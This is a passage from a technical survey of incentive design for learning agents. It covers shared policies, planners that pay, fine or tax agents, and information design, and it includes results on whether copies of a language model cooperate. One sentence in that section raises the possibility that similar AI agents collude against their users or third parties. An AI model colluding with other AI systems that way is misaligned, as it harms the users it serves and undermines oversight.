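The two derivatives agree once the agents have a common payoff. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, prove that if interchangeable agents all receive the same payoff, any local optimum among strategies they all share is a Nash equilibrium. That is, if no small change made by all the agents together would raise the payoff, then no agent could raise it by changing alone, however large the change.

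To see why, suppose that one agent could raise the common payoff by switching to a different strategy. Its expected payoff is linear in its own action probabilities, so even a small step towards the new strategy would help. Since the agents are interchangeable, the payoff would also rise if they all took the same small step, so the shared strategy would not have been a local optimum. This argument fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma because a step towards defection helps the agent that takes it but hurts its partner by more, so always cooperating is the best shared strategy even though it isn't an equilibrium.

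The theorem supports using parameter sharing with a team reward, since gradient methods usually find only local optima, but it doesn't guarantee that the agents will find the best way to divide the work. Emmons and colleagues give the example of two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers. The common payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if both go to the same group. The best strategy that both can share is for each to choose a group by tossing a coin, which gives 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because the other still chooses at random, but together they could get 2 by taking different roles.

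Emmons and colleagues also show that, outside special cases, this weakness appears only when agents randomise: agents at a shared optimum can gain by making small, different changes together if, and only if, at least one of them is randomising. A shared strategy without randomness can therefore be quite stable. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if all choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c. If robots sharing a strategy each chose b with probability one tenth and c otherwise, exactly one would choose b only 39 per cent of the time, so they do better to all choose a.

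### Identical agents that need different roles

Agents that have no way to take different roles lose reward even in large groups. In *Position*, Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026) analyse a game in which N identical agents each choose one of N lanes. An agent alone in its lane adds 1 to the team's reward, and each agent in a shared lane subtracts c. Without labels or differing observations, the agents all follow the same policy, and the only symmetric equilibrium is to choose a lane at random.

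An agent avoids a collision only if each of the other N − 1 agents picks a different lane from its own, so it collides with probability

1 − (1 − 1/N)^(N−1).

This is 0.5 for two agents, 0.58 for four and 0.61 for ten, and it approaches 1 − 1/e, about 0.632, as the group grows. A larger group has more lanes, but also more agents competing for each one. If the penalty for a collision is more than about 0.58, a large group's average reward is negative. Further training can't help, because the agents are already at an equilibrium and all share the team's reward.

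Lee and colleagues accept that agent identities or fixed roles solve this version of the game, since a network that receives an index number can learn to send agent 1 to lane 1, agent 2 to lane 2, and so on. In many tasks, agents can also act differently without such labels, because their observations differ once they stand in different places. In Escape Room, though, if all five agents started with the same view, a shared network without labels would give them the same action probabilities on the first move. Exactly two of them would then go to the lever at most 35 per cent of the time, even if each went with the best probability, 2/5.

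Fixed roles are not enough when the right assignment changes and the agents can't see the change. In a second version of the game, Lee and colleagues changed the correct lanes for four agents every 25 steps without showing the agents the new assignment. Agents with labels kept to outdated roles and needed a signal from a coordinator that could see the change.

### Exploration in a population of 900

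Agents that meet repeatedly can respond to one another's past actions, so the argument from a single round isn't enough to predict what a shared network will learn. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a 30 by 30 grid, each repeatedly playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Each agent received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When only one agent defected, it received 1 + D and the cooperator received −D, so a larger D made the dilemma harsher. One network chose every agent's action from at most six inputs: the agent's own last action, its neighbours' last actions and the level of random exploration, which declined during training.

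With little exploration, the shared network kept cooperation high even at fairly harsh payoffs. As exploration during training increased, cooperation fell steadily. Weng and Lee counted cooperation as collapsed when fewer than 55 per cent of actions were cooperative, and this collapse occurred at smaller values of D as exploration increased. They measured cooperation over 5,000 steps after training, with little randomness, and averaged 30 runs. Cooperation declined in the same way with larger networks and larger populations.

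Training was stable throughout, but the difference between the network's estimates of the values of cooperating and defecting shrank, approaching zero when exploration was high. Weng and Lee attribute this to mixing the experience of agents in different situations. Four cooperating neighbours may reflect lasting cooperation at one stage of training and random exploration at another, but the network receives the same input in both cases.

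Weng and Lee tested this explanation by splitting the population at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. The range of payoffs over which cooperation survived then stopped shrinking at high exploration and partly recovered. However, the ten networks cooperated so much less to begin with that Weng and Lee had to lower the threshold for collapse from 55 per cent cooperation to 15. Splitting the network is therefore a poor remedy for a developer who wants agents to cooperate, even though it made cooperation less sensitive to exploration.

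Richer observations worked better. Giving the network the current exploration level as an input helped a little at low and medium levels but hurt at high ones. Adding how far training had progressed helped a great deal, but only within a narrow range. With both inputs, cooperation stayed stable and even rose slightly as exploration increased.

Weng and Lee conclude that the collapse is a basic limitation of sharing one network, and that extra inputs can delay it but not prevent it. Their result with both inputs gives that conclusion little support. They also compared one network with ten, but not with 900 separate learners, so the experiment can't show how much of the decline comes from sharing and how much from exploration.

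### Do copies of a language model cooperate with each other?

Copies of a language model share their weights when they are in use, whether or not they trained together. Two customers may send assistants built on the same model to negotiate with each other. Unlike the small networks above, a language model can also take into account that its partner is likely to think as it does.

Philosophers disagree about whether that fact should affect the agent's choice, and so about which of the two derivatives to use. An agent following causal decision theory considers only what an action causes. Because its choice doesn't cause its partner's, the agent holds q fixed and defects. An agent following evidential decision theory also considers what the action indicates. If the partner almost always decides as the agent does, choosing to cooperate is evidence that the partner will cooperate too, so the agent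 cooperates.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a Prisoner's Dilemma that paid 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 to a lone defector and 0 to a lone cooperator. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Two copies of any of those eight would therefore almost always have defected against each other, despite having identical weights.

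The researchers then told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X per cent similar to its own, varying X from 0 to 100. Six of the nine models defected every time at 0 and cooperated every time at 100, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a similarity of 80, where it did so 70 per cent of the time, and went back to defecting as the score approached 100. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout. Each figure comes from only ten samples.

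Kundu and colleagues model this behaviour with a similarity b, the probability that the partner makes the same change of strategy as the agent. At b = 0 their equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 it is the best strategy that all the agents can share. With payoffs of 3, 4, 0 and 1, the derivative becomes −1 + 3b, so cooperating is better once b exceeds 1/3, the ratio of cost to benefit. In their own game, where the benefit is 2, the threshold is 1/2.

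The models' choices matched this calculation fairly closely. When the researchers raised the benefit enough to lower the threshold to 1/5 or 1/10, three of the five retested models cooperated almost fully once similarity reached 10 to 30 per cent. In their written reasoning, the models nearly always cited their own payoff and seldom the group's welfare. They cooperated because they expected the partner to match their choice, not because they had adopted a common goal.

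The models' cooperation also seems to depend on whether the other player's choices match their own, rather than on whether it is a copy. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that the models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy.

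This kind of cooperation is fragile. When Kundu and colleagues described the same scores as measuring difference instead of similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 defected throughout and Gemma 4 31B cooperated only at a difference of zero. In a three-player game with the same theoretical threshold of 1/2, only one of the five models tested, Gemini 3 Flash, cooperated at high rates.

The models were also bad at telling whether a score was informative. In one condition, the prompt explained that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which carry no information about how an agent will behave. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised the score as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100 per cent.

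Similarity scores based on real comparisons gave mixed results. Kundu and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same answers to moral or personality questions, and told both models the figure. The pairs then achieved about 72 per cent of the possible gain over mutual defection. They achieved less than 2 per cent when the scores came from a test of expert knowledge, on which the models' answers differed widely. Models that judged the similarity themselves usually rated each other as highly similar, even when their answers had little in common.

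A false score could therefore lead a model to cooperate with an outside agent that intends to defect. If the scores are accurate, similar agents could instead use the same reasoning to collude against their users or third parties.

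## The case for a planner that pays and fines agents

A planner that pays and fines agents leaves each agent its own reward and adds to it or subtracts from it depending on what the agents do, until cooperating earns each agent more than defecting. By contrast, sharing weights leaves each agent's incentives unchanged, and a team reward replaces them.

This approach suits agents that have different owners but meet in a place that one party controls. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) expect many AI agents to be of this kind, and think regulating them directly is as hard as regulating people. A marketplace operator may be unable to retrain such agents, but it can charge them fees and give them rebates. Individual payments also address two weaknesses of a team reward, because an agent can tell what its own action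 earned and the planner can compensate an agent that takes on a role that lowers its own reward.

### Bonuses, fines and promises that nobody collects

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 4, 0 and 1, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so any bonus above 1 for cooperating, or any fine above 1 for defecting, reverses the incentive. With a bonus of 1.5, cooperating earns 4.5 against a cooperator and 1.5 against a defector, while defecting earns 4 and 1. With a fine of 1.5, cooperating earns 3 and 0, while defecting earns 2.5 and −0.5. Cooperating is better by 0.5 in every case, so the bonus and the fine give a learner the same incentive.

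Once both agents cooperate, the bonus costs the planner 3 per round for as long as the game lasts, while the fine costs nothing because nobody defects. The fine only has to remain credible, although a learning agent may need to defect occasionally to discover that it still applies.

The planner's spending also affects which incentive is best. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) subtracts that spending from the population's total payoff. The incentives that maximise this net welfare differ from those that minimise cost or produce the most cooperation.

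Some planners have no power to collect fines. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study a planner that can't take money from agents, forbid actions or change the rules of the game. It can only promise payments that depend on what everyone does. They assume very little about the agents, just that none will use a dominated strategy, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The lowest price at which the planner can bring about a chosen outcome z is then

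k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)],

where Uᵢ is agent i's payoff, x is any strategy it could choose, and z₋ᵢ is what the others do in the chosen outcome. Each agent has to receive as much as it could gain by deviating alone. For mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, that is 1 each, or 2 in total. The planner must also promise each agent slightly more than 1 for cooperating with a defector, but it never has to pay this because both agents cooperate.

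If the chosen outcome is already a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by deviating alone and the price is zero. In Stag Hunt, the planner can promise 2 to any hunter who goes after the stag alone. That hunter then earns 2 instead of 0, more than the 1 from hunting hares. Hunting the stag becomes the best choice whatever the other hunter does, so both hunt it and neither collects the payment.

The same method can assign unequal roles. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent earns 6 if alone on the fast one and 4 if alone on the slow one, but sharing a provider halves these payoffs. The planner promises 10 to agent 1 if both choose the fast provider, and 10 to agent 2 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 now always does better on the fast provider and agent 2 on the slow one, so they choose different providers and the planner pays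 nothing.

These results assume that the planner can observe the agents' actions and knows their payoffs, and that the agents trust its promises. If the planner can't tell which of two games the agents are playing, it may need to make incompatible promises. In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, it would have to promise at least 7 more for one action than for another in the first game, and at least 1 less in the second. A planner that can't calculate suitable payments in advance may be able to learn them.

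### Looking one learning step ahead

A learning planner faces a technical problem because its payments have no direct effect on welfare. Welfare, V, is the sum of the agents' own rewards, so it depends only on their policies. If the planner changes a payment while the policies stay the same, V doesn't change. The derivative of V with respect to the planner's parameters is therefore zero, and the planner can't learn by following it.

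Baumann and colleagues solved this by having the planner predict how its payments will change the agents' next learning step. Let θᵢ be agent i's policy parameters, Vᵢ its expected own reward and Pᵢ the expected payment from the planner, which is negative for a fine. The agent learns by taking a small step that raises the sum of the two:

Δθᵢ = ηᵢ ∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Pᵢ),

where ηᵢ is the size of the step and ∇ᵢ is the derivative with respect to the agent's own parameters. The planner tries to maximise welfare after all the agents have taken their steps. For small steps this is approximately

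V + Σᵢ (Δθᵢ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV.

The payments affect this expression only through the Pᵢ in each agent's step. Its derivative with respect to the planner's parameters θₚ is therefore

Σᵢ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢPᵢ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV.

For each agent, the planner multiplies the effect of the payments on the agent's next learning step by the effect of that step on welfare. It then uses the results to change the payments in the direction that should increase welfare. Baumann and colleagues adapted the idea from LOLA, a method that lets one agent shape another's learning for its own benefit.

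The Prisoner's Dilemma gives a simple example of the rule. If the agents cooperate with probabilities p and q, their expected own rewards are 1 + 3q − p and 1 + 3p − q, and welfare is 2 + 2p + 2q. Suppose the planner pays a bonus b for each act of cooperation, and each agent adjusts its probability directly with step size η. The derivative of the first agent's shaped reward with respect to p is b − 1, and the second agent's derivative with respect to q is the same. Both probabilities therefore change by η(b − 1), and welfare changes by 4η(b − 1).

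This change in welfare increases with b, so the planner raises the bonus. It does so even while b is below 1 and both agents are still learning to defect, because a larger bonus slows this learning. Once b passes 1, the agents begin learning to cooperate.

Nothing in this calculation limits the bonus, so Baumann and colleagues capped each payment or fine at 3 and subtracted a small cost for handing out either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their planner first rewarded cooperation and later switched to punishing defection. Targeting the rarer action requires fewer payments or fines, and the rarer action was cooperation at first and defection later. The amount the planner handed out fell towards zero as defection became rare.

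### Why the planner's results differ between games

Baumann and colleagues tested the planner in three games, with ten runs of 4,000 episodes for each condition. In every game, mutual cooperation gave each player 3 and mutual defection gave each player 1. When only one player defected, the defector received 4 and the cooperator 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 3.5 and 2 in Chicken, and 2 and 0 in Stag Hunt. The table shows the average probability of mutual cooperation at the end of the runs.

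| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner with exact values | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 episodes after switching it off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner that can only redistribute | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner with estimated values | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

The planner had the least room to improve welfare in Chicken. Without it, the agents rarely both cooperated, but one usually yielded to the other, so welfare was already 5.44 out of 6. In the other two games, welfare rose from about 2 to almost 6 with the planner.

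Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in Stag Hunt, so a planner has to stay in place in the other two games, even if it rarely needs to act.

Under redistribution, whatever the planner gives one agent must come from the other. Baumann and colleagues suggest that this works well in Chicken because the planner only has to discourage one agent from taking advantage of the other, which it can do by moving reward from the lone defector to the lone cooperator. In Stag Hunt, they argue, the most effective intervention is to make mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less so, but redistribution can't do this for both agents at once.

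But redistribution could in principle solve all three games. In Stag Hunt, moving 1.5 from a lone defector to a lone cooperator would leave them with 0.5 and 1.5. Cooperating would then earn more than defecting, both against a cooperator (3 rather than 0.5) and against a defector (1.5 rather than 1). The planner's results in this game also had a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, as one would expect if about seven of the ten runs reached almost full cooperation and three failed completely.

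The look-ahead rule itself may explain those failures. Welfare in this Stag Hunt is 2 + 4pq, where p and q are the two agents' probabilities of cooperating, so a small increase in p raises welfare by 4q times that increase. If q is close to zero, the rule gives the planner almost no incentive to encourage the first agent to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the multiplier is always 2. A planner in Stag Hunt therefore has to act before cooperation becomes so rare that this incentive disappears.

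The planner also did worse when it had to estimate values from the agents' play instead of calculating them exactly. It handed out four to eleven times as much per round, yet produced less cooperation in every game. The drop was smallest in Stag Hunt, where inaccurate payments can be enough because the game's own rewards keep the agents cooperating once they cooperate often enough.

Baumann and colleagues also tested the planner on a Prisoner's Dilemma with ten agents, which learned to cooperate with high probability. But all of these games lasted a single round, and each learner had only one number to adjust.

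### Meta-gradients in larger games

In Cleanup, a planner has no formula for welfare, and each agent's policy is a neural network. Yang and colleagues extended the look-ahead idea to such games with a method called MetaGrad. The planner is a neural network with parameters η, which observes the state and the agents' actions and sets payments. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and receive payments under the current η.
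2. Each agent updates its policy using its shaped reward.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. The planner uses welfare in the new episode to update η.

For the last step, the planner applies the chain rule,

dJ/dη = Σᵢ (dθ̂ᵢ/dη)ᵀ (dJ/dθ̂ᵢ) − dψ/dη,

where θ̂ᵢ is agent i's policy after its update, J is the planner's objective and ψ is the cost of the payments. The method takes its name from the derivative dθ̂ᵢ/dη, a meta-gradient, which measures how the payments altered the agent's own learning. The second episode also serves as the agents' next batch of experience, so the planner doesn't need extra episodes.

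An ordinary reinforcement learning planner has no such derivative and must learn from the welfare that follows its payments. But a payment changes the agents' behaviour only after they have learned from it, often over many episodes, so welfare in the episode of the payment contains no information about whether it helped. Yang and colleagues found that an ordinary planner succeeded in only one of eight runs in Escape Room, and that run used the same random seed as the search that had chosen the planner's settings.

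MetaGrad could pay between 0 and 2 for each kind of action in Escape Room. An agent loses 1 by pulling the lever, so a payment slightly above 1 makes this worthwhile. With five agents and two needed at the lever, the best total is 28, or about 26 after subtracting the two payments, and MetaGrad reached that lower figure. With ten agents and five needed at the lever, it reached about 40, again the maximum after payments. In a two-agent version, it learned to pay the agent at the lever and to stop paying the one that left through the door.

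In a two-agent game of Cleanup on a small map, MetaGrad rewarded one agent for cleaning while the other collected apples. Total reward came close to that of a single controller acting for both agents. With the ordinary planner, the agents sometimes cleaned, but then both rushed for the apples.

Yang and colleagues also tested taxation in Gather-Trade-Build, a simulated economy from the AI Economist, an earlier project on learned tax policy. Agents with different skills collect materials, trade them and build houses for income. The planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets ten times per episode and divides the revenue equally among the agents. Its objective is total income multiplied by a measure of equality. MetaGrad scored higher on this objective than either an ordinary planner or the US federal tax rates, although each method had only four runs.

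One run shows the danger of looking only one update ahead. After 1,300 episodes, MetaGrad had raised taxes on skilled agents so much that incomes were nearly equal, and its score rose sharply. The agents then learned that extra work earned them little, and production collapsed, reaching its lowest point at around 8,900 episodes. It recovered after the planner changed the taxes. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) instead judges incentives by the equilibrium that the agents would eventually reach. It applies this method to games that can be described by a payoff table, and Gather-Trade-Build is not one of them.

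### Planners that cannot see inside the agents

MetaGrad needs access to the agents' parameters and learning updates, which independent owners are unlikely to provide. Yang and colleagues suggest that the planner could instead train models that imitate the agents. *IQ-Flow* needs neither this access nor imitation models, because it works only from a record of the agents' observations, actions and rewards.

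From this record, IQ-Flow estimates each action's long-run value both for the group's total reward and for the agent's own reward plus the planner's payment. It then adjusts the payments until the action that is best for the group also earns the agent the most, given what the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means making greed and fear negative. IQ-Flow makes no adjustment where the agent's interest and the group's already agree. MetaGrad tries to steer the agents' next update, whereas IQ-Flow changes the game so that any competent self-interested learner should end up cooperating.

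IQ-Flow removed the dilemma in the repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. In Escape Room it reached totals of 28 with five agents and 45 with ten. MetaGrad's totals of 26 and 40 represent the same best outcomes, but they are lower because they subtract the planner's payments. However, the *IQ-Flow* team couldn't reproduce MetaGrad's success with ten agents. In their implementation, MetaGrad did about as badly as having no planner, so its published result may depend on details of the set-up.

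In two-agent Cleanup, IQ-Flow matched agents trained on a shared reward. MetaGrad came close but also rewarded the agent harvesting apples, which needed no incentive. But IQ-Flow's results became erratic late in training as the agents' policies drifted away from the experience it had learned from, so the team restarted the agents every 1,000 episodes.

In the most encouraging result, new agents under a trained and then frozen IQ-Flow planner learned much faster and earned more than agents with a shared reward. If this holds in larger games, a planner could improve on a shared reward even when one developer owns all the agents. The comparison leaves out the experience needed to train the planner, so the benefit is clearest for a planner that serves many generations of agents.

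Simpler methods called bandit algorithms may work just as well in games like these. They try different payment schemes and increasingly choose the ones that have produced high welfare. *Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared three bandit algorithms with MetaGrad in versions of Harvest, Cleanup and Escape Room, and all three did at least as well as MetaGrad. In Escape Room, MetaGrad also performed just as well when its planner observed nothing, so a fixed list of payments was enough there.

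Gasztowtt and colleagues then used a language model as the planner. They gave it a description of the game and the schemes it had already tried, with their results, and asked it to propose the next one. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both small models by 2024 standards, found good schemes in fewer trials than any of the other methods. Like the bandit algorithms, the language models needed no access to the agents' parameters. However, the agents had to adapt to each scheme before it could be evaluated, which is easy in a simulation but could be slow and costly in a real market.

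### A tax on the harm an agent causes

The methods so far search for payments that work, without a rule for how large a payment should be. Economics offers one based on externalities, which are effects on others that an agent's own reward leaves out, such as pollution from a factory. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing harmful externalities, as a carbon tax does, to give whoever causes the harm a reason to avoid it.

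Hua, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *LOPT*, train a planner to set such taxes for learning agents. They define the externality of agent i's action as the welfare it costs the group when everyone else does what is best for the group:

Eᵢ = Q(best actions by everyone) − Q(agent i's action, best actions by the others),

where Q is the expected total return of all the agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives 6, and defecting against a cooperator reduces this to 4. The tax on defection is therefore 2. A lone defector keeps 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. The formula assumes that the partner cooperates, so the tax is still 2 when the partner actually defects. Mutual defection then leaves each agent with −1, and cooperating would earn 0. Greed and fear are both −1, so cooperation becomes dominant.

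The equations in the paper contain a sign error. Hua and colleagues define the adjustment as the positive difference above and then add it to the agent's reward, which would give the lone defector 4 + 2 = 6 and make the dilemma worse. The adjustment must be subtracted, because their proof requires a harmful action to earn the agent less after the adjustment than the cooperative action does.

Also, the formula measures the change in total welfare, which differs slightly from the harm to others. When one agent defects against a cooperator, the cooperator's reward falls from 3 to 0, but welfare falls by only 2 because the defector gains 1. Pigou's tax would equal the full harm of 3.

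Whether the tax equals the loss of total welfare or the harm to others can determine whether it works. In Chicken with payoffs of 3, 4, 1 and 0, going straight while the other driver swerves reduces welfare from 6 to 5. The formula's tax is therefore 1, which leaves the driver with 3, the same as swerving. A tax equal to the harm to the other driver would be 2 and would make swerving strictly better. More generally, a tax on the loss of welfare fails to deter an agent whose gain is more than half the harm it does to others.

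In practice the planner in LOPT doesn't calculate its taxes from this formula, so it can charge more. It observes the state, the actions and the rewards, and then sets a tax rate θᵢ and a share of the revenue δᵢ for each agent. The agent's reward changes by

Fᵢ = −θᵢrᵢ + δᵢ Σⱼ θⱼrⱼ.

Each agent pays a fraction of what it earned and receives part of what the planner collected. The planner learns the rates by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize the agents' total reward. It can save tax revenue to pay agents later, and a penalty during training encourages it to balance taxes and payments.

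Hua and colleagues prove two theorems about this scheme. The first is that some set of rates reproduces the formula's tax exactly, provided that each agent can treat the others' actions as part of its environment. The second is that a planner whose taxes maximise welfare will arrive at a tax "qualitatively equivalent" to the formula's, if one ignores how the agents influence one another. They argue that if a harmful action still left an agent better off after tax, some agent would choose it, and better taxes would allow higher welfare.

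Both assumptions leave out much of what makes social dilemmas hard for learning agents, whose best choices change as the others learn. The conclusion about a welfare-maximising planner is also weak, because any tax large enough to change the agent's choice would satisfy it. Neither theorem shows that reinforcement learning will find a planner that maximises welfare, so the support for LOPT comes mainly from its experiments.

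In two small versions of Escape Room, LOPT reached the highest possible total reward, which is 9 when one of two agents is needed at the lever and 8 when two of three are needed there. The agents escaped in a single step. The planner taxed whoever went through the door and paid those at the lever, so going to the lever no longer left an agent worse off than staying put.

In two-agent Cleanup, LOPT came close to the best possible total on 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 maps. It also did better than three other learning methods in a five-agent version on an 18 by 25 map. In one five-agent episode, one agent cleaned full-time, two divided their time between cleaning and harvesting, and two only harvested. Heavy taxes on the harvesters funded payments to the cleaners.

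LOPT's success in Escape Room is surprising, because its planner learns in the ordinary way that Yang and colleagues found almost useless in that game. Its tax may be easier to learn than their payments, or the game may be easier with two or three agents than with five. Hua and colleagues didn't compare LOPT with MetaGrad or IQ-Flow, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

A planner can also reach Pigou's tax with a much simpler rule, at least when agents choose amounts instead of separate actions. In *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), each agent chooses a quantity xᵢ, such as how much electricity to use, and tries to minimise its private cost plus a charge pᵢxᵢ. The planner raises pᵢ when an increase in xᵢ would raise the total cost to society, and lowers pᵢ when it would reduce that cost. The planner doesn't need to know the agents'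 private costs or predict how they will respond.

The charges stop changing when no small change in any agent's quantity would reduce the total cost. If that total is the sum of the agents' private costs, each agent's charge per unit then equals the harm that one more unit would do to everyone else, which is the tax Pigou proposed.

Vasileiou and colleagues prove that, under demanding conditions, this process reaches the best outcome for society. The total cost must have a single lowest point, and the agents' game must have exactly one equilibrium for any set of charges, which rules out games such as Stag Hunt. The agents must also adapt much faster than the planner changes its charges, and the planner must already know a range of charges that contains the right ones.

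## The case for influencing agents only through information

A designer who can't retrain, pay or fine agents may still control what they know. Information design is the study of what information to give agents so that their own decisions lead to the outcome the designer wants. Its main attraction is that it doesn't change agents' rewards or the choices open to them.

Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, describe a designer who chooses the players' information but can't change their available actions or payoffs, or force them to act. A planner that pays and fines instead changes the payoffs and takes the information as given. Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *Informational Design of Dynamic Multi-Agent System*, think information design suits agents with their own internal reward systems, whether people or programs.

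### When an agent has reason to follow advice

A signal is a message whose probability depends on something the designer knows, and a signalling scheme gives the probability of each signal in each situation. In the standard theory, the designer commits to a scheme in advance and the agents know it. The designer loses nothing by sending only recommendations, because advice to take an action can replace any signal that would lead an agent to choose it.

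Let s be what the agent doesn't know, such as the state of the world or its partner's action, and let μ(s) be the probability it gives to s before any advice. If the designer recommends action a with probability φ(a | s), Bayes' rule gives the agent's updated belief:

μ(s | a) = μ(s)φ(a | s) / Σₛ′ μ(s′)φ(a | s′).

The agent has reason to follow the advice if, under this belief, a earns at least as much as every alternative a′:

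Σₛ μ(s | a)[u(s, a) − u(s, a′)] ≥ 0,

where u is the agent's payoff. The denominator in Bayes' rule is positive and the same for every s, so multiplying by it leaves the obedience constraint:

Σₛ μ(s)φ(a | s)[u(s, a) − u(s, a′)] ≥ 0.

With several agents, the constraint must hold for each of them, assuming the others follow their own advice. Game theorists call the result a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974.

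### Advice that works in Chicken and fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In Chicken with payoffs of 3, 4, 1 and 0, suppose the designer picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both agents swerve, only the first swerves, or only the second does. The designer then privately advises each agent whether to swerve.

An agent advised to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so it earns 4 by obeying and 3 by disobeying. An agent advised to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving then earns (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and going straight earns (4 + 0)/2 = 2, so the agent gains nothing by disobeying. If both obey, they never crash, and each earns (3 + 1 + 4)/3 = 8/3 on average, compared with 2 in the equilibrium where both choose at random.

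The advice has to be private, because an agent that knew the other was about to swerve would go straight. A public coin toss could decide which one swerves, but that gives each agent only 2.5 on average. Even with private advice, both can swerve in at most a third of encounters, because an agent will obey advice to swerve only if the other is then at least as likely to go straight as to swerve. The highest average payoff from advice is therefore 8/3, short of the 3 that each would earn if both always swerved.

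At that limit, an agent advised to swerve is indifferent between swerving and going straight, so small errors in the recommendations matter. *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) points out that the standard theory assumes error-free recommendations, which real coordination devices rarely provide. If each recommendation had a small, independent chance of being reversed, going straight would become slightly better than obeying advice to swerve. The designer can leave a margin for error by recommending mutual swerving 30 per cent of the time and each one-sided outcome 35 per cent. Obeying advice to swerve then earns 1.92, compared with 1.85 for going straight, and the average payoff falls only to 2.65.

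Information alone cannot produce cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Advice can change what an agent expects its partner to do, but defecting earns more whatever the agent expects. A recommendation to cooperate therefore always violates the obedience constraint, which requires that agents do at least as well by following advice as by ignoring it. A mediator that acts for the agents, instead of advising them, can produce cooperation by cooperating on one agent's behalf only if the other agent also uses the mediator.

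In Stag Hunt, advice to hunt the stag satisfies the constraint, because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. But if both hunters have learned to ignore advice and hunt hares, neither gains by being the first to listen. Advice therefore needs the agents' trust even in games where it could help them coordinate.

### The recommendation letter

A designer may also know facts about the world that the agents don't, and can influence them by choosing what to tell them. This is often called persuasion, a name Dughmi uses for the whole field in *Algorithmic Information Structure Design*. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains it with a standard example in which a professor writes letters to a company about graduating students. One third of the students are strong and two thirds are weak, but only the professor knows which are which.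 The company gains 1 by hiring a strong student, loses 1 by hiring a weak one and gets 0 if it doesn't hire. The professor gains 1 for every student hired.

Suppose the professor recommends every strong student and a fraction x of the weak ones. Hiring everyone with a recommendation earns the company 1/3 − 2x/3 per student, which is at least zero when x is at most 1/2. The professor earns 1/3 + 2x/3, so the professor does best by recommending just under half of the weak students.

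| Letters | Professor's average payoff | Company's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All strong students and just under half of the weak | Almost 2/3 | Just above 0 |

In the last case, the company follows the recommendation because hiring is still slightly better than not hiring, but the professor gets almost all of the gain. The total payoff is 2/3 whether the letters are honest or misleading, since the company loses 1 and the professor gains 1 for each weak student hired. So even a professor who wanted to maximise welfare would have no reason to prefer honesty.

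### Training a sender and a receiver

Lin and colleagues extended this problem to agents that learn over many steps, in what they call a Markov signalling game. At each step, the sender observes the full state s, while the receiver sees only part of it, o. The sender chooses a message σ, and the receiver then chooses an action a based on the message and its own observation. The action determines both agents' rewards and the next state. Messages don't directly affect either agent's reward, so the sender can gain only by influencing the receiver's actions.

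The sender learns by following what Lin and colleagues call the signalling gradient,

∇V ∝ E[W(s, a)(∇ log φ(σ | s, o) + ∇ log π(a | o, σ))],

where V is the sender's expected return, W(s, a) is that return after action a in state s, π is the receiver's policy and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the sender's parameters. The first term in the inner brackets gives the ordinary policy gradient, applied to messages. The second measures how changing the message would change the receiver's action. Unlike a planner that sets payments, the sender doesn't have to look ahead to the receiver's next learning step, because a message affects behaviour immediately.

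Lin and colleagues argue that the ordinary policy gradient is biased because it omits the second term, but this is doubtful. If the receiver's policy is fixed, the sender's parameters affect the receiver's actions only by changing the messages, and the ordinary gradient already includes that effect. The second term may still help in practice, but the support for it has to come from experiments.

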